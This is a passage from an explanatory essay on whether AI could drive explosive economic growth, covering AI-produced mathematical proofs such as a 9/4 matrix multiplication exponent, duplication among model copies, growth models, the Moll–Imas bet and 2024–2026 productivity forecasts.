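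Two results about linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under many simple constraints, came out in November. Sophie Huiberts, a linear programming researcher, describes them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) as solutions to the field's two big open problems. One is an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the data have. The other disproves a conjecture about paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes.

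### What was new about matrix multiplication

The matrix multiplication result makes it easier to separate what the model contributed from what people did. The usual method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces the total to about n^2.81. Decades of further work lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true limit to be 2.

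OpenAI's model started from the multiplication of polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, explains the central step with a more general version of the model's construction. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial, Q, by each of P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄. Instead of doing four multiplications, we multiply Q by three differences and add up the results:

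Q(P₁ − zP₂) + zQ(P₂ − zP₃) + z²Q(P₃ − zP₄) = QP₁ − z³QP₄

The terms in the middle cancel. If the chain is long enough, QP₁ contains only low powers of z and the last product only high ones, so we can read off both and then work out the rest one at a time. A chain of 30 multiplications gives 31 products.

This alone saves nothing, because each difference is slightly longer than the polynomials it replaces. But a long chain leaves a gap of unused powers between the two end products, and part of another product fits into that gap. With polynomials of ten terms, 30 multiplications of slightly longer polynomials give 31 full products and the middle part of another. Repeating the trick in many variables multiplies the gain and lowers the exponent towards 2.25.

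People had posed the problem and developed much of the theory behind the proof, including a framework that Strassen published in the 1980s. The model's proof showed that faster algorithms exist but did not construct one. Within a month, Pass and Shpilka each published an explicit algorithm, Shpilka's in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) explained the bound for every number system in which division works, whereas OpenAI had proved it only for the complex numbers.

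Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that three other mathematicians showed this type of argument could not get below 9/4. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that no method can, which would make the exponent exactly 9/4, and released a Lean version of the result.

The decisive steps in both directions therefore came from AI, and people explained and extended the first. That is hard to reconcile with the assumption that AI only condenses what people already know. But the result does not yet count as an idea in the economic sense, because it does not let anyone produce more. The new algorithm would be faster only for matrices far too large for any computer.

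### How original the proofs are

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked for new methods in 38 of the 372 groups of results, chosen because their problems are prominent. An AI system read each group, searched the literature for similar methods and gave a verdict. Many verdicts were "new" or a new combination of known parts, and only one was "incremental". These verdicts are provisional because the literature searches were incomplete and no experts have confirmed the verdicts.

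The most common pattern was applying an established method in a new setting. One proof used a 1983 theorem about a certain kind of map to answer a question about the structure of an infinite group. Xie found no new theory comparable to the great frameworks of modern mathematics. Some constructions closely resembled earlier work that the manuscripts did not cite. The matrix multiplication proof, for instance, followed a template from a 2026 paper by two human researchers.

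The feedback loop does not require research to produce new frameworks. In Weitzman's account, described earlier, new ideas are combinations of old ones, and a useful new combination adds to A, which is what the growth models need. Someone who thinks real originality means a new framework could conclude that AI still lacks it, but most human research would fail the same test.

At least one of the AI's methods has already led to further work. Xie used a lemma from a proof about the limits of simple computing circuits to extend the result to a wider class of circuits.

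Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can check a proof at once, whereas testing a drug or a new material takes much longer. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can produce new ideas, but weaker evidence about how quickly it would do so in research that depends on experiments.

### Solving problems and choosing them

OpenAI's October release answered questions that people had asked. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Harris (2026) made a similar point in June in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, writing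 that the primary goal of mathematics is "to expand human understanding".

OpenAI partly agrees. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes OpenAI's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says the company has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

Whether this matters for growth depends on who uses the results. If only people can build on a proof, and they must understand it first, human attention limits how fast AI's discoveries add to the stock of ideas. Nine mathematicians verified and explained the unit-distance proof. Giving the same attention to all 372 groups of results at once would take more than 3,300 people. If AI systems can build on each other's proofs, growth would not require people to understand them first, though human understanding may still be the point of mathematics.

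AI can already do some of the checking. Liu reports that OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent flags possible errors and another tests whether they are real, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

Choosing what to study is a separate ability from solving problems. *ai in mathematics 2026 from assistant to top researcher* (2026), a post by a mathematician in Madrid, reports that the view among mathematicians a few weeks earlier was that AI could carry out research but not decide its direction. The October results do not test this view, because solving 372 problems from an existing list does not show that a model can choose which problems to study.

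If only people could write such lists, posing problems would be a weak link, like the choice of hypotheses in Jones's example.

In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 scientists, 68 percent had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The figure doesn't show whether the scientists or ChatGPT contributed the important part of those ideas. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* mentions a survey in which about 40 percent of researchers who actively use AI expected models to run entire research projects without human direction by 2030.

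### How much research AI already does

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Under Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth, with a β of 1 for software, doing 26 percent of software research would contribute 0.26 to a sum that has to exceed 1. Even this overstates AI's contribution, because leading work under supervision does not replace the supervisors. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting a high number, and nobody outside the company has repeated the measurement. The rapid rise since February is more informative than the level, provided that Anthropic used the same method in both months.

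A broader survey suggests smaller effects elsewhere. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and they reported that it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week.

If these scientists work 40 hours a week and spend the time saved on more research, they get about 21 percent more done. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, a permanent increase of that size across all research would eventually make the stock of ideas about 6 percent larger. This is a level effect, like that of the earlier research tools.

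The survey also asked scientists about their backlog of untested hypotheses. About 41 percent said it had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

An untested hypothesis does not yet count as an idea here, because nobody knows whether it works. If AI mostly adds to the backlog, counting the hypotheses it generates would overstate its contribution to growth. However, the answers are scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can also grow when laboratory funding is cut.

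### When searchers look in the same places

Even if AI has new ideas, having more AI researchers helps only if they do not all have the same ones. The parameter λ in the idea production function captures this duplication.

Suppose a field has 100 equally promising approaches, each leading to a different discovery, and every researcher independently picks one at random. Ten researchers cover 9.6 approaches on average, and 20 cover 18.2. Doubling their number increases discoveries by 90 percent, which corresponds to a λ of 0.93. A hundred researchers cover 63 approaches and 200 cover 87, an increase of only 37 percent. λ falls to 0.45 because, even though the researchers choose independently, more of them pick the same approaches.

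Another problem is that copies of an AI system can share blind spots. Suppose a problem requires a certain way of thinking, and any given model has a 20 percent chance of being capable of it. Each copy of a capable model has a 5 percent chance of solving the problem, while copies of other models have no chance. If we don't know whether a model is capable, a single attempt therefore has a 1 percent chance of success. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

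| Number of attempts | Every attempt by a different model | Five models, copied equally | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 67% | 20% |

With ten attempts, copies of one model do nearly as well as different models. After the first hundred, more copies of the same model add almost nothing, and λ is close to zero. Five models with 200 copies each succeed more than three times as often as one model with 1,000 copies.

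Almeida and colleagues set λ at 0.8, and Jones used 0.75 in his model of the industrial revolution. These values describe people, who also duplicate each other's work. The returns to research that economists have measured already include this duplication, so they would overstate the returns to AI research only if copies duplicate each other's work more than people do.

The difference could decide whether growth explodes, which requires the sum to exceed 1. The sum is 1.33 in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, but it would be about 0.69 if duplication lowered λ from 1 to 0.5 in every research field.

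### How similar AI's ideas are

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas, and about 200 were left after they removed near-duplicates. If the number of distinct ideas rises as a power of the number of attempts, this implies a λ of about 0.64. But new ideas became rarer as the model generated more, so λ would have been lower for further attempts.

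Using several models adds less variety than one might expect. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) tested many language models and found that different models often gave similar answers to open-ended requests. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, for example, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gave creativity tests to people and language models, and found that the models' answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

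One likely reason is that companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. The five models in the table above then count as fewer than five. Still, short creative answers are an imperfect guide to research, where a model can run calculations, discard what fails and try again.

Liu notes that days after OpenAI disproved the unit-distance conjecture, Anthropic reported that its model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. The second disproof was equally impressive as evidence of ability, but it added little to the stock of ideas. People make simultaneous discoveries too, so one case cannot show that AI systems make them more often.

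AI may also narrow the range of subjects human scientists work on, as it appeared to in the study of scientific papers described earlier. Bazzichi and colleagues mention a possible cause, the streetlight effect, in which AI draws researchers towards well-explored subjects because those subjects have the most data. The narrowing in the earlier study was small compared with the increase in papers, and both may partly reflect which scientists choose to use AI.

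More capable AI could have the opposite effect. In models by Joshua Gans that Bazzichi and colleagues discuss, limited AI encourages incremental work by making familiar subjects easier to study. Scientists turn to more novel questions only when AI becomes capable enough.

### What happened when people tested AI's ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto also compared AI's ideas with those of experts. They recruited more than 100 researchers in language processing, some to write ideas and others to judge both sets without knowing which came from AI. On a ten-point scale, the judges rated the AI's ideas 5.6 for novelty on average and the experts' 4.8. They rated the AI's ideas slightly lower for feasibility.

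In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out ideas assigned at random. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which reviewers judged without knowing where the idea had come from. Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

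The result is a reason not to judge AI's contribution by how its proposals read. It also makes the growing backlog of untested hypotheses less encouraging, because a promising hypothesis may be more likely to disappoint if AI wrote it. But the experiment used a model from 2024, and what AI can do in mathematics has changed a great deal since then. We would learn more by repeating the experiment with current models than by arguing further about the old result.

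### How copies could be made to differ

Copies of an AI model that start out identical can do different work, because developers can give them different instructions, tools and data, or train them further in different specialities. After a month on plant genetics, a copy will suggest different experiments from one that has worked on batteries.

Liu's examples suggest that the way copies work together also affects what they find. In one, GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of a known geometry theorem even with an expert's guidance. A system called Pharos, which organises agents running on the same model into something like a research group, found one in 20 hours without help. In another example, newer models checked a number theory paper 12 times without finding an error, while OSVerify found an error using an older model.

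Liu selected these cases to illustrate systems developed with collaborators, and they don't separate the effect of organisation from that of more computing. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a model's first answer reveals everything its copies could find.

Copies can also share their findings immediately, which people cannot. In the earlier example, 100 researchers choosing independently cover only 63 of the 100 approaches. If 100 copies keep a shared list and each takes an approach that no other has tried, they cover all 100. Doubling the number of copies from 50 to 100 then doubles the number of discoveries, so λ is 1. Independence is valuable because it prevents everyone from choosing the same approach, but coordination can do that better.

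A common list helps only with approaches that the copies can recognise as worth trying, so it does not remove a blind spot they all share. Sharing results can also create new overlap if one promising early result leads every copy to drop its own line of work. A laboratory could keep some groups of copies separate for a time, though they would repeat some work.

People are also less independent than Kremer's simple model implies. They attend the same universities, read the same journals and avoid problems with a bad reputation. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once others consider it hard. Quanta Magazine reports that AI found an object that mathematicians had struggled to find partly because an influential 1996 paper had asserted that it could not exist.

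Even a single model may add variety to the world's research if its blind spots differ from people's. This benefit is greatest for the first few systems and shrinks as their copies multiply.

The feedback loop also depends on how much it costs to make copies differ from one another. As output rises, people can afford more copies, each for the price of the chips it runs on. Giving a copy different instructions adds almost nothing to that cost, but training a model from scratch on different data requires another large training run. If cheap methods are enough to make copies explore different ideas, a growing number of chips can do much of what a growing population once did. Useful research effort will grow more slowly than the number of copies if only separately trained models have sufficiently different ideas.

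## From new ideas to output to more computing power

A farming village with a better plough had more food, so more of its children survived, and some of them could become inventors. Nobody had to plan this. With AI, turning new ideas into more computing power takes a series of decisions. Companies have to turn a discovery into something that customers will pay for or that cuts costs. Investors then have to choose to spend the proceeds on chips, power and research rather than on something else.

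Spending on computing can rise before output does, because investors can buy chips now with money they expect to earn later. Population growth did not work this way, since parents could not feed their children with future harvests. But spending on computing can also stop before output catches up.

### A model that explodes, and five reasons to doubt it

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, but call growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. They are responding to people such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent.

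One suggestion is to ask how much richer we expect to be in 15 years before naming a growth rate. For an economy to double in 15 years, it must grow by 4.7 percent a year, and to become ten times as rich, it must grow by 16.6 percent a year. This is a useful check on careless predictions. But our sense of what is plausible comes from living with 2 percent growth, so it may mislead us if the mechanism behind growth changes.

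Moll and Imas also agree that theory allows an explosion. They say a textbook growth model, the Solow model, produces one with innocent-looking numbers once machines replace labour. In that model, people invest a fixed share of output in machines. If machines do all the work, so that Y = A·K, a shortage of workers no longer limits growth, and the stock of machines grows at the rate

s·A − d

where s is the share of output invested and d is the rate at which machines wear out. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of such models, interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

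With s at 20 percent and d at 5 percent, growth reaches 10 percent only if each dollar of machines produces at least 75 cents of output a year. At 33 cents, roughly what a dollar of capital produces today with people's help, growth would be less than 2 percent. Fast growth therefore requires machines that can replace people and that produce enough for what they cost.

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five things to be true at once:

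1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

If each of the five had a 70 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only 17 percent. But they are hardly independent, since an AI that could automate research would probably automate much other work too.

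Moll has bet $40,000 on his view. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho pay a total of $240,000 if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Otherwise they receive $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Because growth is measured from the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At these odds, the bet favours Moll's side if the chance of such growth is below 20 percent.

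Moll's bet is safer than the essay's claim. If the economy grew by 12 percent in 2032, he would win the bet even though the essay would be wrong.

### How much automation, and how soon

Rapid growth may need less automation than the essay's first assumption requires. In *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from Epoch AI, investment pays for computing power and better software, which determine which tasks AI can do. Automating tasks raises output, and part of that output pays for more AI. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent requires automating 50 to 70 percent.

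These results already include weak links, with a σ of about 0.61. Potlogea and Ho then added three more obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors don't know how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent once AI had automated 40 percent of tasks.

The weakness of this reply is its timing. The default simulation has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The model does not explicitly include the time companies take to adopt a technology or the robots needed for physical work. It is more useful for estimating how much automation would be enough than for predicting when it might happen.

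*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, treats adoption separately. In its extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks by 2030, and businesses use it for 60 percent of the work in those tasks, or about 30 percent of all work. Output is then 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15 percent a year, close to the rate that would settle Moll's bet.

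In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, AI is used for 12 percent of work, and output is 8.3 percent higher by 2030. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so the scenarios are a poor argument for any particular date. But the scenarios narrow the disagreement with Moll and Imas, because most of the difference between 8 and 32 percent comes from how many tasks AI affects, how widely businesses use it and how much it saves on each task.

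The result also depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. The State of AI, a newsletter, reports that when Korinek and colleagues halve their measure of this speed, the gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32 to 21.3 percent. They originally chose a high value because computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and companies can finance it on world markets. Delays in delivering chips or supplying data centres with electricity would therefore weaken the link, even if every company wanted to adopt AI.

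Trammell and Korinek argue more generally that automation will spread in the longer term. If a machine can do a job at any price, rising wages will eventually make the machine worth buying. But this could take a long time. Suppose a machine costs $600,000 a year and the worker it would replace earns $60,000. If wages rise by 2 percent a year and the machine's price doesn't change, the machine becomes competitive after about 116 years. Their argument is compatible with Moll and Imas's view, since Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

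### Spending on what machines cannot provide

Even if companies adopt AI quickly, people may spend most of their money on other things as automated goods become cheap. *What will be scarce?*, an essay in Imas's newsletter, predicts a growing "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them. On the supply side, Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that automating the tasks in a job need not eliminate the job. Moll and Imas count such "messy jobs" among the things that could hold growth back.

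Real GDP growth is roughly an average of growth in different sectors, weighted by each sector's share of spending. If 20 percent of spending goes to automated goods whose output grows by 30 percent a year, and 80 percent goes to human services that grow by 0.5 percent, the economy grows by 6.4 percent. If the share of human services rises to 90 percent, growth falls to about 3.5 percent. Explosive growth in one sector can therefore look moderate in the national figures.

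But the feedback loop depends more on computing power and research than on consumer services such as haircuts. Trammell and Korinek show that machines can keep multiplying as long as they can build other machines without human help, even if people remain necessary for making consumer goods. If people and machines are equally important in making consumer goods and σ is 1, a machine stock that grows by 30 percent a year raises consumption by 15 percent a year. If σ is below 1, the amount of human work available eventually limits consumption, while the machines keep multiplying. For a time, the supply of AI researchers could then grow explosively while consumption grows only moderately. It is unclear why investors would keep paying for this unless they expected the research to remove the remaining limits.

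Scarce physical inputs raise a similar problem. According to Trammell and Korinek, less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, and that share is not noticeably rising. They use Zeira's formula for growth, g/(1 − m), where g is the rate at which technology improves and m is capital's share of income. If automation raises m from 33 to 95 percent and the other 5 percent goes to natural resources, a 1 percent annual improvement in technology produces annual growth of 20 percent instead of 1.5 percent.

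That calculation assumes a σ of 1 between natural resources and everything else. With a lower σ, the share of income going to natural resources would rise towards 100 percent, and growth would eventually stall. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, since humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the earth. This is a good reply to the claim that resources will soon run out, but a weaker one to concerns about the next ten years, because solar panels and power lines must be built before data centres can use that energy.

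### Machines do not go shopping

In the old loop, each additional person both produced and consumed. A chip adds to production but not to consumer demand. If AI replaces workers and leaves them without income, the AI's owners have to find other customers.

*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, also from Imas's newsletter, illustrates the problem with an economy that produces only fish and coconuts. Machines take over both industries, so workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners each want ten fish and ten coconuts, for a total demand of 200 units. The machines could produce 10,000 units, and the owners could build more machines, but they have no reason to.

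Saving theory offers a reply. The more a machine earns, the more an investor can consume later by giving up some consumption now. In the standard theory, people plan for their consumption to grow at the rate

(return on investment − impatience) / curvature

Impatience is the annual rate at which people discount the future, and curvature measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With impatience at 2 percent and a curvature of 2, a return of 10 percent leads people to plan for growth of 4 percent a year. If better machines raise the return to 20 percent, planned growth rises to 9 percent, and a return of 40 percent raises it to 19 percent. Trammell and Korinek conclude that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration as long as curvature is below some limit. They also cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital save more than people who live mainly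 off wages, so a shift of income towards capital could leave more money for machines.

The conclusion fails if curvature rises without limit as people get richer. The owners in the fish and coconut economy are an extreme example, because an eleventh fish is worth nothing to them. So the two arguments rest on different assumptions about whether rich people's wants have a limit. Real owners can want things other than fish, including longer lives, space travel or more research for its own sake. Governments could also tax the owners and give the money to displaced workers, who would spend it.

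Neither simulation tests this objection. Korinek and colleagues leave out the feedback in which unemployment reduces demand, and they don't explicitly model saving decisions. *GATE* avoids the problem by having a single planner make all investments for the benefit of a typical household, so the planner never has to find a customer, get a loan or outbid a competitor.

This planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or about 24 percent of world output. By comparison, the Stargate project of OpenAI and its partners, then one of the largest commitments, was for $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho explain that the planner would invest so much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that. They see the gap between the planner's investment and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit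 that their model may leave out something that investors can see. Because the gap is so large, the possibility that the model is incomplete deserves at least as much weight.

### When each innovation quickly replaces the last

A company also has to keep enough of the gains from its research to justify funding more. Suppose a project costs $10 million and the resulting product earns $2 million a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, ten years of those profits are worth $15.4 million today, so the project is worthwhile. If a competitor's AI is expected to find something better after three years, the profits are worth only $5.4 million, and the project is not worth funding.

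Aghion, Jones and Jones take this idea to its limit in the appendix to their paper. In their model, a new general-purpose technology first has to appear, and then human researchers have to invent a product that uses it. AI makes the first stage instantaneous, so a new technology appears as soon as somebody has found a use for the last one. Innovators can then expect competitors to start work on a replacement immediately. They conclude that people stop doing research, and growth fades to zero because nobody puts the newest technology to use.

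The equations in the appendix support only a weaker conclusion. In them, a product keeps earning money until researchers finish its replacement. If people stopped doing research, no replacement would arrive, the existing product would stay profitable, and it would again be worth inventing a better one. When the first stage takes no time, the equations reduce to a standard model of competing innovators, in which some people normally keep doing research. Faster replacement therefore makes human research less attractive but does not generally end it.

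Aghion, Jones and Jones add two qualifications. Growth can still explode if machines can also do the second stage. And if speeding up the first stage costs money, nobody has a reason to pay for it once human research has stopped.

The incentive problem remains when machines do all the research, because somebody still has to pay for their chips. Patents and public funding can help. An AI company can also use discoveries in its own business without selling them, for example to train its next model more cheaply. In Epoch's simulations, letting developers capture only part of the value of their research barely changed investment in the first year. When investors were also uncertain how much work AI could automate, investment fell from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. That suggests uncertainty could matter more than imitation, although the investor in these simulations is still a planner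 without competitors.

### Whether all five assumptions are necessary

The assumption about cyber incidents has the least economic analysis behind it. A single attack that destroys data or equipment lowers the level of output, but growth can then resume. Attacks would hold growth down for years only if the damage increased along with the economy or made companies afraid to use AI. Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their model, so even their extreme scenario does not address this concern.

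Their extreme scenario casts doubt on the fifth assumption. Growth reaches 15 percent in 2030, and almost all of it comes from using AI for existing work. Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent because physical tasks continue to hold research back. Korinek and colleagues call this estimate a likely lower bound, since they omit some of the feedback between research and automation. *GATE* also produces double-digit growth, although the only technical progress it includes comes from research on AI hardware and software.

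So a few years of double-digit growth do not seem to require explosive progress in technology as a whole, and Moll could lose his bet without it. Such progress matters much more for the feedback loop, because the growth rate doesn't keep rising without new ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. Moll and Imas could agree with that and still claim that explosive growth is unlikely within 15 years. The replies from growth theory are much stronger on whether explosive growth is possible than on how soon it would happen.

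### How the forecasts have changed since 2024

Two years ago, the best-known dispute was about much smaller numbers. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise TFP by 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied with the same formula and arrived at 0.68 points. In both cases, the gain over the whole period is

exposed tasks × share worth automating × cost saving × labour's share

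MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs and has since added those of Korinek and colleagues:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those that AI takes on | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
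| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total gain in TFP | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

(Korinek and colleagues state cost savings as logarithms, converted here to percentages. Multiplying their columns therefore gives lower totals than those shown, for example 9.9 percent instead of 13.4 in the extreme scenario.)

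The tenfold gap between the two 2024 forecasts comes from differences in three inputs, which multiply. Aghion and Bunel assumed three times as many exposed tasks, about twice the share worth automating and one and a half times the saving. The formula leaves out the feedback loop because it counts only cheaper production of existing goods and services. Aghion and Bunel made this point themselves in a later column with Xavier Jaravel, *What AI means for growth and jobs*, which distinguishes automating production from automating the search for new ideas.

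Forecasts that count as cautious are much higher now than they were then. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent is 2 to 3 points above the recent US growth rate. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points would add only about 1 point to growth, even with the additional investment that higher productivity brings. The sceptics of 2026 therefore expect an effect two to three times as large as the one in the optimistic reply of 2024. Acemoglu's estimate is now close to the modest scenario.

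### Spending ahead of output

The US economy grew by about 1.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. This is an annual rate of 4.3 percent, which is how much the economy would grow if it kept up that pace for a year.

This falls within Moll and Imas's range, but it is weak evidence that AI's discoveries are raising output. GDP counts the construction of a data centre as it happens, whether or not the AI ever discovers anything useful. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, statisticians subtract the $6 billion of imports, and GDP is $4 billion higher before the computers are switched on.

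Some of the bias runs the other way. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), an opinion article, points out that companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense. GDP then does not count the model as an investment, even though the model may remain useful for years. The article concludes that the figures overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its broader effects. It compares this with the early years of information technology, when statistics missed some of the productivity gains.

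Productivity figures come closer to measuring whether AI helps people produce more. US output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That is above the 1.6 percent average since 2007 but below the 2.3 percent average of the six decades before.

If AI caused the entire half-point improvement over the recent average, Aghion and Bunel's forecast would look much better than Acemoglu's. But productivity growth often changes by more than half a point from one year to the next for unrelated reasons, and an effect of 0.07 points would be too small to detect in these data. So far, the figures don't rule out either forecast, and they show no explosive growth.

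Investors are already buying the computing power. Data centres worldwide may require $6.7 trillion of investment, according to an estimate quoted by the IMF article. Companies can borrow to pay for it. Financing can also be circular, for example when a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. Both companies can then report growth without any new money from customers.

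Borrowing lets the loop start before AI has raised output much, but the debt must be repaid on schedule. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion at 5 percent interest to buy chips that last five years. To repay the debt over those five years, it needs about $23 billion a year after paying for electricity and staff. If customers pay enough to cover all this, the company can borrow again and buy better chips. If useful discoveries take ten years to reach customers, the debt will come due and the chips will wear out before the company earns anything from those discoveries.
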